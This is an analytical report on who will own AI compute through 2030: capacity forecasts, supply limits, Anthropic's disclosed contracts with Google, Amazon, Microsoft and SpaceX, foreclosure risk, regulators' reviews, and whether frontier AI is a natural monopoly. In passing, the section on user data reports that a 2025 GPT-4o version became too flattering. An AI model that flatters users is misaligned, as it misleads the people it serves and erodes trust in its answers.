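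SemiAnalysis cut its forecast again in December. It now expects the world outside China to add 38 gigawatts in 2028, down from 50.5, according to 金融界's *SemiAnalysis大幅下调2028年AI算力需求预测* (2026), a Chinese news report. It also expects spending on AI chips to be lower in 2028 than in 2027. Frontier developers added $35 billion of annualised revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and $33 billion in the third, but SemiAnalysis expects them to add only $20 billion to $25 billion in the fourth. It thinks the market for AI coding tools is becoming saturated, and that falling prices are offsetting some of the growth in use.

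This is a problem for Patel's argument, because the two developers' ability to outbid others depends on their revenue. But their share of compute could stay about the same even if the total falls. OpenAI accounts for only 6 of the 12.5 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis removed. If the world adds about 45 gigawatts in 2028, including China, and OpenAI and Anthropic take half, they will have about a third of the world's watts, only slightly less than in the lower case in the table.

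### Chip factories, power and local opposition

Chip production is another limit. According to figures discussed in the interview, a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems needs about 55,000 silicon wafers made with one of TSMC's most advanced processes and 170,000 memory wafers. Investing about $6 billion in chip factories can produce an extra gigawatt of chips every year, a small expense compared with the $50 billion or more it costs to build a gigawatt of data-centre capacity.

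The factories' suppliers are slow to expand. The most advanced chips require ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, whose mirrors come from the German company Carl Zeiss. Patel expected ASML to make about 100 of the machines in 2030. He thought that Zeiss could expand faster with more money, but that every other company in the supply chain would have to do the same, and he didn't expect that by 2028.

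Europe 2031 used an earlier estimate of Patel's to calculate a ceiling on AI chip production. About 700 EUV machines should exist by 2031, and if half of their capacity went to AI chips, they could produce enough chips for 390 to 430 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031. Europe 2031's own forecast is a little lower, at about 370 gigawatts of total capacity in 2031, with annual growth slowing from 2.2 times now to 1.25 times by then.

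Developers also need data centres to house the chips. SemiAnalysis forecast in November that 5.8 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity, which companies had planned to open between mid-2027 and mid-2028, would be delayed. Etiido Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers as massive gigawatt projects* that both companies have been looking for sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt-scale projects are running late.

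Many data centre developers now plan to generate their own electricity. The Better Data Center Project counted 177 gigawatts of planned gas power for this purpose. Anthropic has reportedly spent $3.4 billion to secure 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators.

Local opposition could delay or stop some projects. Patel mentioned a ban in New York, moratoriums in Texas and an attempt in Ohio to make data-centre companies pay their neighbours' property taxes. Compute Forecast's *US Midterms 2026, Part 1* (2026) lists local opposition and the Democrats' gains in the November elections among the political risks to new projects.

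These limits affect concentration in different ways. A shortage of chips or sites raises prices for everyone, which may help the developers with the highest revenue per megawatt. A shortage of finance hurts OpenAI and Anthropic more, because they rent some of their capacity from smaller cloud companies that depend on loans to build it. Google and Meta can build with their own money for longer.

### Owners who keep their chips

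Patel's argument also depends on owners being willing to rent out their compute. He wondered whether Google, Meta or Amazon would sell the two developers all the compute they would need. Google and Meta have their own frontier models, and they already make money by using AI chips for advertising and recommendations.

Patel said even small companies can earn more than $10 million to $15 million per megawatt by renting chips, downloading an open-weight model such as the Chinese model Kimi, and selling access to it. This limits how far the price of compute can fall, and the price was already rising in August 2026. Patel thought it might have to reach $25 million or $40 million per megawatt before other buyers gave up enough compute for OpenAI and Anthropic to reach 100 gigawatts.

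He nevertheless expected most compute to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt at the end of 2027. A typical cloud company has to find a customer before it builds, because lenders want a signed contract. The customer can therefore agree on a price long before chips are scarce. SpaceX and Meta can afford to build first and look for customers later, when the finished capacity is worth more.

OpenAI and Anthropic's advantage would also shrink if they couldn't sell their best models. Patel said safety concerns and regulation were already delaying releases, which let competing models catch up with the ones on sale. He expected this to hold down revenue per megawatt and make it harder for the two developers to outbid others.

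### The largest owners in 2030

The hyperscalers' 71 per cent share of AI compute at the end of 2025 is a poor guide to 2030, because most of the chips in use in 2030 don't exist yet and shares will depend on who buys them. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tomasz Tunguz, 2026) reports that hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion in data-centre products that Nvidia sold in its third quarter. Smaller cloud companies and AI developers bought the other 44 per cent. Their share had been 45 per cent the quarter before, and Nvidia had since tightened the financing it offers them.

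Hyperscalers also have the chips they design themselves. If they keep buying about 56 per cent of Nvidia's output, but Google and Amazon sell about half of their own chips to other companies, the hyperscalers' share of all compute will fall towards 55 per cent. If Google and Amazon keep most of their own chips, the share could stay near 70 per cent. A range of 55 to 70 per cent for 2030 seems reasonable if no large new buyer appears.

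The November cuts make the upper half of that range more likely. SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of Nvidia's AI computing revenue by 39 per cent for 2028 and 66 per cent for 2030. It did not change its forecasts for Broadcom's shipments of custom chips, which include Google's TPUs, or for Amazon's Trainium chips in 2027 and 2028. Nvidia sells more to small cloud companies, which are having more trouble raising money.

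Synergy Research Group expects hyperscalers' share of all data centre capacity to rise from 48 per cent in 2025 to 67 per cent in 2031, as reported in CRN's *Data Center Market Share Face-Off*. Of that 67 per cent, 40 points would be in buildings they own and 27 in buildings they lease. The figures cover ordinary business computing as well as AI, and they show hyperscalers gaining share from companies' own server rooms, so they are weak evidence about competition between owners of AI compute.

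Google is the most likely of the five to stay first, because it is already well ahead and its supply of TPUs doesn't depend on Nvidia. But the share it owns could shrink if more of Broadcom's TPUs go to outside customers.

SpaceX could become one of the largest owners of compute. Patel called it "a big new entrant" for 2027 and expected it to rent much of its new compute to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has already committed about $85 billion to SpaceX, according to Parekh. At the highest prices it has charged, SpaceX could recover the cost of its chips and buildings in about a year, which gives it the money and incentive to build more.

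Meta was also building without a customer, and Patel thought it could use the compute for its own models or rent it out at high prices. Its position has since become less certain. The December report says that Meta's capital spending might fall by 40 per cent.

### Developers that build their own sites

OpenAI and Anthropic are also becoming owners of compute. Klein writes that the AI labs "are becoming hyperscalers". OpenAI is designing its own chips, and Anthropic is buying TPUs to install in data centres that other companies build and run.

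The Louisiana site shows how ownership can be split. Hut 8, a former bitcoin-mining company, is building a 330-megawatt campus near Baton Rouge. Fluidstack will lease and operate it, and Anthropic will supply the TPUs. The site should begin running in the second quarter of 2027. Anthropic will own chips there but not the building, and it won't have to pay a cloud company's profit margin on them.

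Anthropic owns almost no compute, so even if it buys many more chips, it will probably rent most of its compute for several years. Patel suggested that a developer might borrow at 20 per cent interest to build its own capacity if it would otherwise have to rent from SpaceX at $50 million per megawatt. At more normal prices, a developer has less reason to take that risk.

### What a bust would do

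All these forecasts assume that spending on AI infrastructure continues in some form. A sharp fall in spending would not necessarily spread compute among more companies. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler, chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, warns that a bust like those of the railway era could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

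Smaller cloud companies have borrowed heavily to buy chips, and many depend on a few customers. If those customers cut back, the cloud companies may have to sell their chips and sites cheaply. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could buy those chips and sites because they have other profitable businesses.

Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* also considers consolidation after a bust, and argues that the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier booms widely are missing this time. It sees open-weight models as one possible exception, because others could keep using them even if the companies that made them failed.

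A bust could hurt some of the largest companies too. AIStockWire counts about $300 billion of contracts for Oracle, all from OpenAI. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would be left with expensive data centres and no other customer of that size. OpenAI and Anthropic might shrink or lose their independence. Ownership of compute would probably become more concentrated, but OpenAI and Anthropic would be less likely to use most of it, because Google and Meta could keep running their own chips.

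### China and Europe

According to Europe 2031, China had about 11 per cent of the world's AI compute by electric power in early 2026, roughly twice its share by computing power. Europe 2031 projects that China's share by electric power will reach about 15 per cent in 2031, which would be about 56 of 370 gigawatts.

Patel expects faster growth in China after a slow start. In August he said that China was getting less than 10 per cent of new capacity and would have 30 gigawatts or less in 2028. By then, new Chinese chip factories should be making millions of AI chips a year, enough to add 5 to 10 gigawatts that year. He thought it "completely reasonable" that China could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, some of it with foreign chips.

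China could therefore have as much as 80 gigawatts at the end of 2029, well above Europe 2031's figure for two years later. The total depends partly on whether the United States and its allies keep restricting sales of chip-making equipment, and on how quickly China can make its own. Patel estimated that 50 gigawatts of mostly Chinese chips would do as much work as 20 gigawatts of American ones. At that ratio, 80 gigawatts would do the work of about 32 gigawatts of American ones.

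OpenAI and Anthropic would each have about 35 gigawatts at the end of 2028 if they took half of that year's additions. Either company alone would then have slightly more computing power in 2028 than all of China a year later. Patel accepted a similar comparison in the interview, as long as nothing slowed the American developers down. If Anthropic instead had the 15 gigawatts that Measured AI projects, it would have less computing power than China.

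Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute. Europe 2031 forecasts that this share will rise to 8 per cent in 2028 and fall back to slightly over 5 per cent in 2031, even though capacity grows from 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21. France would have 37 per cent of the European total. The forecast assumes that companies build most of the data centres they have announced. With a much more ambitious policy, Europe might reach 15 per cent, with most of the gain coming from the United States' share.

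In the main forecast, the United States would have just under 70 per cent of compute and the rest of the world about 11 per cent. These shares are based on where data centres are located, and American companies may own or use many of the data centres in other countries.

### Ranges for 2029 and 2030

The world's AI compute could plausibly be anywhere from 250 to 400 gigawatts at the end of 2030:

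- About 250 gigawatts, if the world adds 45 gigawatts in 2028, in line with SemiAnalysis's December forecast plus a small amount for China, and then the same again in 2029 and 2030. The total at the end of 2029 would be about 210.
- About 300 gigawatts, if growth slows as Europe 2031 expects. This comes from working back one year from its 2031 total.
- About 400 gigawatts, if the world follows Patel's August figures, adding about 95 gigawatts in 2029 and 100 in 2030. The total at the end of 2029 would be about 295.

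In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted 435 gigawatts for 2030, but Europe 2031 expects the group's next forecast to be lower.

The range for OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share is much wider.

| Assumption | End of 2029 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples | 63% | 84% |
| They take half of all new capacity from 2028, with Patel's August figures for the world | 40% | 43% |
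| Each has 15 gigawatts in 2028 and 30 in 2030, and the world adds 45 gigawatts a year | 20% | 24% |

The top row measures computing power and the other two measure watts. The bottom row is based on a figure of 30 gigawatts for Anthropic in 2030, which Better Data Center Project attributes to "some analysts", and on the assumption that OpenAI will have the same.

The top row looks unlikely now that SemiAnalysis expects spending on AI chips to fall in 2028. The bottom row may start too low, since it gives Anthropic 15 gigawatts in 2028, no more than Anthropic had already contracted by October 2026. The two developers' combined share of the world's AI compute, measured in watts, will most likely be between a quarter and just under half in 2030. They would reach a clear majority only if their revenue growth sped up again and Google, Meta and other owners rented out compute that they now use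 themselves.

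## What power do compute owners have over the developers that rent from them?

Compute owners can charge developers high prices in 2026 because compute is scarce, but they would find it hard to cut off a large customer that has several suppliers and long contracts. The best-documented example is Anthropic, which rents almost all of its compute. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, and its November amendments describe the company's main contracts, which it had to disclose when it applied to sell shares to the public.

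### What Anthropic has promised to pay

News reports gave very different totals for Anthropic's commitments because they counted different things. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with leased chips. Forlini reached $542 billion to $567 billion by adding $417 billion of signed contracts to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for extra Google TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. Forlini dated the $417 billion to the end of 2025, but Global Data Center Hub's figures show no more than about $105 billion of commitments then. Anthropic must therefore have signed most of it in 2026.

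The amendment of 2 November listed $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, "substantially all" of it for compute and infrastructure, according to the text quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). This figure is higher than the October totals because it includes leases and newer contracts. It seems to leave out the extra TPU capacity, which would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

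A second amendment raised Anthropic's compute commitments to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half is due before the end of 2030. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it can pay for now.

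Some of these commitments are much firmer than others. The table combines the terms in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) with the amended amounts in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | How Anthropic could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
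| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to mid-2033 | After a serious breach, or for any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google and others (extra TPUs) | Estimated $125 billion to $150 billion, 2028 to 2031 | The amount depends on delivery, deployment and price |

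Anthropic owes the three cloud companies $276.2 billion even if it never uses the capacity.

*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) classes another $213.8 billion of the November total as conditional or open to cancellation. Some suppliers still have to find financing, buildings or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on its site. Only $4.3 billion of the conditional amount falls due by September 2027. SpaceX would charge about $12 billion for June to September 2027 alone, so the $213.8 billion can't include all the SpaceX payments that Anthropic could avoid. Firm commitments are therefore at most $682 billion, about three-quarters of the total.

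### Suppliers that are also investors, customers and competitors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft both supply Anthropic and compete with it, so they could put their own compute needs first. Anthropic told investors that they may also "gain insight" into its operations and compute requirements, which "could inform their competitive strategies". A cloud company can see roughly how much capacity a developer is ordering, and when, long before the developer releases a new model.

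Google holds about 14 per cent of Anthropic. It bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more, on conditions that include revenue targets. Amazon bought about $5 billion in April and offered up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for compute capacity under their commercial contracts. Anthropic therefore has a financial reason to keep expanding on Amazon's cloud, even if another supplier makes a better offer.

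Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic give them little formal control. Their agreements cap Google's ownership at 14.99 per cent and Amazon's at 12 per cent, although each investor can waive its own cap. Business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. Anthropic's founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the board. Any power the cloud companies have over Anthropic comes mainly from their contracts and from its need for more compute than it has already ordered.

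### The SpaceX agreements

SpaceX is a direct competitor through SpaceXAI, and Anthropic has less protection from it than from the cloud companies. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the terms that the two companies disclosed a few months apart:

- In June, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, or roughly $3,850 per GPU each month. After three months, either company could cancel with 90 days' notice.
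- In October, the price was about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither company could give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other.

The monthly bill rose about two and a half times, but Anthropic also got more capacity, so the increase doesn't show that SpaceX raised its price per chip. At the earliest, one agreement could end in April 2027 and the other at the end of May.

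SpaceX wanted the right to leave the deal, and Elon Musk wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". SpaceX also told the US securities regulator that it could use the capacity for its own models or, because frontier compute was so scarce, easily rent it to others.

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that SpaceX could use the notice period to cancel and then offer Anthropic the same compute at two to three times the price, which Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. Musk replied that the clause could also work against SpaceX, which would earn less if compute became plentiful, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese news report.

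Palihapitiya's prices look too high. Patel put SpaceX's current prices at $25 million to $40 million per megawatt a year, so two to three times as much would be $50 million to $120 million. Anthropic was earning at most about $50 million per megawatt from serving customers in mid-2026. At those prices, it would make little or nothing on most of that compute and would do better to give up some of it. SpaceX could still raise the price substantially before reaching that point.

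At the same prices, a bill of $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, would pay for about 0.9 to 1.5 gigawatts, which is a rough estimate of what Anthropic would lose without SpaceX. That is about 18% to 30% of the 5 gigawatts that Parekh reports Anthropic will have at the end of 2026. Anthropic says that customers already want more compute than it can supply. If it lost the SpaceX capacity, it would have to turn some of them away or take chips from research.

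Anthropic could not quickly order a replacement, because it normally buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, and SpaceX has to give only three months' notice. But other capacity is already on the way. In the forecast that Parekh reports, Anthropic grows from 5 to 9.5 gigawatts during 2027, or almost 0.4 gigawatts a month. At that rate, losing SpaceX would set it back about three or four months, or longer if the new sites were delayed.

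Anthropic, rather than SpaceX, may end their compute deal. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, more than half its total compute bill, and said this compute cost "significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. SpaceX reported almost the same amount in revenue from its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own sites open. Musk said SpaceX would be happy to take the compute back, but he expected the opposite to happen, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

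### When an owner would gain from cutting off a competitor

Foreclosure means that the owner of an input refuses to supply a competitor, delays supply or raises the price in order to weaken that competitor. A high price alone does not show foreclosure, because an owner with no AI models of its own would also charge more in a shortage. The owner must be able to do real damage to the competitor, and the gain to its own products must exceed the rental income it gives up.

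Google's Gemini models compete with Claude, but Google would lose revenue if it stopped renting compute to Anthropic, whose minimum payments to it average about $16.5 billion a year. To replace that revenue by taking Anthropic's customers, Google would have to win about a quarter of Anthropic's sales, and many of those customers might choose OpenAI instead. Google would also lose money on its stake in Anthropic, which Fortune (2026) valued at about $135 billion in June 2026. At that valuation, a 10 per cent fall in Anthropic's value would have cost Google $13.5 billion.

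A shortage makes foreclosure cheaper, however. If other developers are waiting for chips, Google can rent the same capacity to them and lose very little rent, or it can give the capacity to DeepMind. Either way, it would still take the loss on its shares.

Google would break its contract if it openly refused to supply compute that Anthropic has already ordered, but it could refuse to sell more or deliver late. Deliberate delay is harder to prove because many projects run late for ordinary reasons. Microsoft, for example, told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. Anthropic can cancel the part of its Microsoft contract that covers undelivered capacity, which would save money but not replace the missing chips.

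The companies' disclosures don't show any owner deliberately withholding compute from Anthropic. The SpaceX agreements are evidence of the opposite, since SpaceX rented a whole data centre to Anthropic, a competitor with better models. One reason may be that SpaceX couldn't use the site well itself. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres.

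### What protects developers

A developer's best protection is having several suppliers. Anthropic's software can move work between four kinds of chip, so an owner that raises its price risks losing future orders. This helps less in a shortage, because the software can only move work to chips that Anthropic has already secured, and other suppliers may have none to spare.

Long contracts protect Anthropic from sudden price rises but expose it to a fall in demand. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had contracted to buy only about $10.8 billion of future services. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company plans for growth near the bottom tenth of its forecasts so that it can meet its obligations.

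Owners also need the revenue. SpaceX now makes more than half of its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Google pays $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, 2026). If both customers left, SpaceX would lose about $4 billion a month. That potential loss protects Anthropic better than Musk's promise in July not to sabotage it, reported in Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026).

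Anthropic is also trying to depend less on cloud companies by leasing chips for its own dedicated data centres, a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. The first data centre opened in 2026, and the rent on the chips comes to $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic still needs Broadcom to lease it equipment and offer up to $42 billion of financing, and it needs Google's TPU designs. Google would have less control over these chips than over those in its own data centres, though it could still influence the supply of new chips.

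### How OpenAI's position differs

OpenAI once depended much more heavily on a single compute owner. Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, and then had the right to match other companies' offers to supply new capacity. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Microsoft kept a stake of about 27 per cent in OpenAI.

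OpenAI's past accounts show how much it depended on Microsoft. About 81 per cent of its cost of revenue, and close to half of its total costs of $34 billion, went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. OpenAI has since signed large contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and others.

Oracle and CoreWeave don't build frontier models, so they would gain little by weakening OpenAI. They also need its business, particularly Oracle, which has about $300 billion of contracts with OpenAI. Anthropic gets much of its compute from Google and SpaceX, which both compete with it directly. OpenAI therefore faces less risk than Anthropic of foreclosure, in which a supplier restricts a rival's access to compute. It is more exposed to suppliers running out of money, since CoreWeave and Oracle have borrowed heavily to build data centers for it.

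### What competition authorities have done

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information. A year later, its staff reported in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* that the cloud companies had received shares of the developers' equity or revenue, along with some rights to be consulted, to exercise control or to be an exclusive supplier. Developers had to spend much of the money invested in them on the investor's cloud services.

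The FTC's staff said that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could make it harder for other developers to get compute and skilled engineers, make it more expensive for the partnered developers to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lack. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Anthropic's filing suggests that switching is still a concern, because Amazon's financing depends on capacity targets and the minimum payments run for years. But Anthropic added SpaceX and Microsoft as large suppliers after the period the FTC studied.

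American authorities have since left the main partnerships in place. In March 2025 the Justice Department dropped its proposal, in the search monopoly case, to force Google to sell its stake in Anthropic, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. The FTC has reportedly continued a wider investigation of Microsoft that covers its cloud and AI businesses.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the same partnerships under merger law. In 2024 it decided that it could not investigate Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic as mergers. In March 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. It took into account that OpenAI had become less reliant on Microsoft for compute.

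In July 2025 a CMA inquiry group found that competition in the cloud market as a whole was not working well and that customers had difficulty switching providers. It recommended that the CMA consider using new powers to set specific rules for Amazon and Microsoft. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether the two companies' cloud services should face similar rules under the EU's Digital Markets Act. Such rules could make it easier to move data and software between clouds, but they would not create more chips or require an owner to rent them to a competitor.

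### Who has the stronger hand in 2026

Owners with capacity available at short notice have more bargaining power than developers for now. SpaceX charges two or three times what a megawatt of compute usually costs, and Anthropic pays because it can still earn more than that by serving customers. Paying this price raised Anthropic's compute spending from 48 cents of each dollar of revenue in the second quarter to 58 cents in the third, and turned its operating profit into a loss.

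Amazon, Google and Microsoft have more power over Anthropic's new orders than over the capacity it has already ordered, which they have to deliver on agreed terms. Even with new orders, they have reasons to be careful, since Anthropic's $110 billion minimum commitment to Amazon is about 19 per cent of all the future business Amazon's cloud division has under contract.

The balance of power between Anthropic and SpaceX could change during 2027. Musk hopes to add about 10 gigawatts that year, which would leave SpaceX looking for customers just as Anthropic's cheaper capacity arrives. If local opposition or a lack of financing delays new data centres, owners of finished ones will be able to charge more for longer. A fall in demand for AI would give owners less power over price, but Anthropic would still owe them the minimum payments. If it couldn't pay the hundreds of billions of dollars it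 owed, the cloud companies might have to renegotiate.

Smaller developers are in a weaker position in all of these cases. They can't offer an owner tens of billions of dollars a year, and few could afford to make their models run on four kinds of chip. An owner could refuse to renew a small developer's contract and lose little revenue.

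## Does more compute secure a lasting lead in capability?

A developer needs a lot of compute to reach the frontier, but having the most has not yet kept anyone ahead for long. OpenAI held the highest score on one broad measure of AI capability for about seven months in 2025. Google then overtook it and stayed ahead for 23 days. Some economists still think the market tends to shrink to one or a few developers, because the best models keep getting more expensive to create and a single model can serve everyone. If that tendency is strong enough, frontier AI is a natural monopoly.

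### What makes a monopoly natural

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it at a lower cost than two or more firms could. Economists call such costs subadditive. Let *C*(*q*) be the cost of producing a quantity *q*. However two firms divide the total quantity *Q* into *q*₁ and *q*₂,

*C*(*Q*) < *C*(*q*₁) + *C*(*q*₂)

and the same holds for three or more firms.

A fixed cost can have this effect. Suppose a developer spends *F* to create a model and *c* to answer each request. One developer answering all *Q* requests spends *F* + *cQ*. Two developers that each create a model together spend 2*F* + *cQ* to answer the same *Q* requests.

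Whether a market is a natural monopoly depends on its costs, not on how many firms are in it today. Several firms can compete in a natural monopoly for years, each paying for its own model or railway line, before most of them fail or merge.

The definition also assumes that the firms sell the same thing. Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024) include this assumption among their criteria in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, an assessment for the research organisation RAND. Their other criteria are economies of scale, economies of scope (one model can do many kinds of work), sunk costs that a firm can't recover if it leaves the market, and network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. They class research, training data and the compute for training as fixed costs, and serving as a less significant variable cost. Serving has since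 become much more expensive, and took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

### Why frontier AI might tend towards monopoly

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) compares AI with the online platform markets of the early 2000s. Those markets also had many entrants and years of heavy losses before a few firms came to dominate. Today's fierce competition between AI developers could end the same way.

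Korinek and Vipra's main concern is the rising cost of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. The compute to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million in 2023, and spending on frontier training runs had been multiplying by about 3.1 each year. At that rate, a single run would cost about $350 billion in 2030. As the cost rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. But the market for AI is growing too, and they did not know whether it would grow faster than the cost.

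Successful developers can also buy more compute, which is why Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to outbid other developers. Skilled researchers prefer to work where they have enough chips to try their ideas, so a new developer often has to hire people away from the leaders and pay them extra to move.

Data from users can improve the next model, although Korinek and Vipra don't consider this the main source of better quality. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that such data can even help a developer that is behind, if each additional batch is worth much less than the one before.

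AI models can help developers build better models. Google said in 2024 that AI was writing more than a quarter of its new code. A developer whose internal models are better than its competitors' could improve faster and extend its lead, as long as further progress doesn't become too difficult too quickly.

GPT-4 had a clear technological lead when Vipra and Korinek (2023) published *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that scored higher than the original GPT-4.

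### Can a follower catch up cheaply?

Goldstein and Salib argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (*Minnesota Law Review*, 2026) that training the world's best model is very expensive but matching it six months later is cheap. Their main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, while DeepSeek trained V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million in late 2024.

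They give two reasons why followers can do this. First, better methods halve the compute needed to train a model of a given quality about every eight months, according to an Epoch AI estimate they cite. Second, capability rises slowly with compute, so a developer with much less compute can still get close to the leader's capability.

Falling costs don't make it cheap to match a model within six months. If costs halve every eight months, matching a model costs about 60 per cent of the original price after six months, 35 per cent after a year and 12 per cent after two years. DeepSeek V3 came out about 21 months after GPT-4, not one year as Goldstein and Salib write. The trend alone would have cut the cost from $100 million to about $16 million by then. DeepSeek did better than the trend, but the model it was following was much more than six months old.

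The $5 million also leaves out DeepSeek's research. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this in a footnote, but reply that OpenAI's figure does too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million. That is true of copying V3, but a company that wants to keep up with each new frontier model also has to pay for its own research. Final training runs took 12 per cent of research and development compute at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, the two Chinese developers that published their accounts. If DeepSeek's share was similar, V3 cost $22 million to $42 million in compute, including research, which is still much less than GPT-4's training run alone.

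The second reason comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall as training compute increases. A simple version is

*L* = *aC*^(−α)

where *L* is the loss (a measure of the errors), *C* is training compute, and *a* and α are constants. Early studies of language models found that α was about 0.05. With that value, a model trained on a tenth of the compute has a loss only 12 per cent higher, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

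But a model that is nearly as good at predicting text may be worth much less to customers. Anthropic earns much more per megawatt than companies that serve free open-weight models, so it can outbid them for chips. A company can therefore follow the leader fairly cheaply, particularly after a year or two, but it doesn't get an equivalent product.

### Are training costs small compared with the market?

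Goldstein and Salib also argue that training costs little compared with what AI earns. They estimate that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train and that OpenAI spent perhaps $5 billion a year serving its models, while its 2025 revenue was more than $13 billion. A $1 billion entry cost would not keep competitors out of a market that large.

This comparison includes the final training run but not the research behind it. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and used about half of its compute for research and development. Its fixed costs were therefore closer to $8 billion than $1 billion, before salaries.

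The difference matters for how much one firm could save by serving the whole market. Suppose there are two identical developers:

| Cost of each developer's research and training | Cost of each developer's serving | Total for two developers | Total if one served everyone | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 billion | $12 billion | $11 billion | 8% |
| $8 billion | $8 billion | $32 billion | $24 billion | 25% |

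A single firm is cheaper in both cases, so both meet the definition of a natural monopoly. A low fixed cost makes the waste from competition small, but doesn't remove it.

Goldstein and Salib answer this with the example of a ping-pong ball factory. Once the first factory is at full capacity, a second company can build the next one as cheaply as the first company could. The argument works for data centres but not for models, because a developer can copy its model to a new data centre at almost no cost, whereas a competitor has to create its own.

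Their stronger argument is that nobody knows which research will succeed. The 25 per cent saving depends on all of a second developer's research being duplication, which it isn't if that developer tries different ideas. One firm serving everyone would save money on today's models, but might be slower to find better ones.

### Do users' data and preferences favour one firm?

Goldstein and Salib think user data is no longer important, because most progress now comes from reinforcement learning. In this method, a model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The developer needs good problems and good ways of checking answers more than it needs many users. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became too flattering.

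Reinforcement learning has not displaced pretraining as completely as some suggest. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, also thought that gains from larger pretraining runs were fading, and expected that many more companies would then be able to build frontier models. But Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, concluded from OpenAI's results to November 2026 that these gains were not fading.

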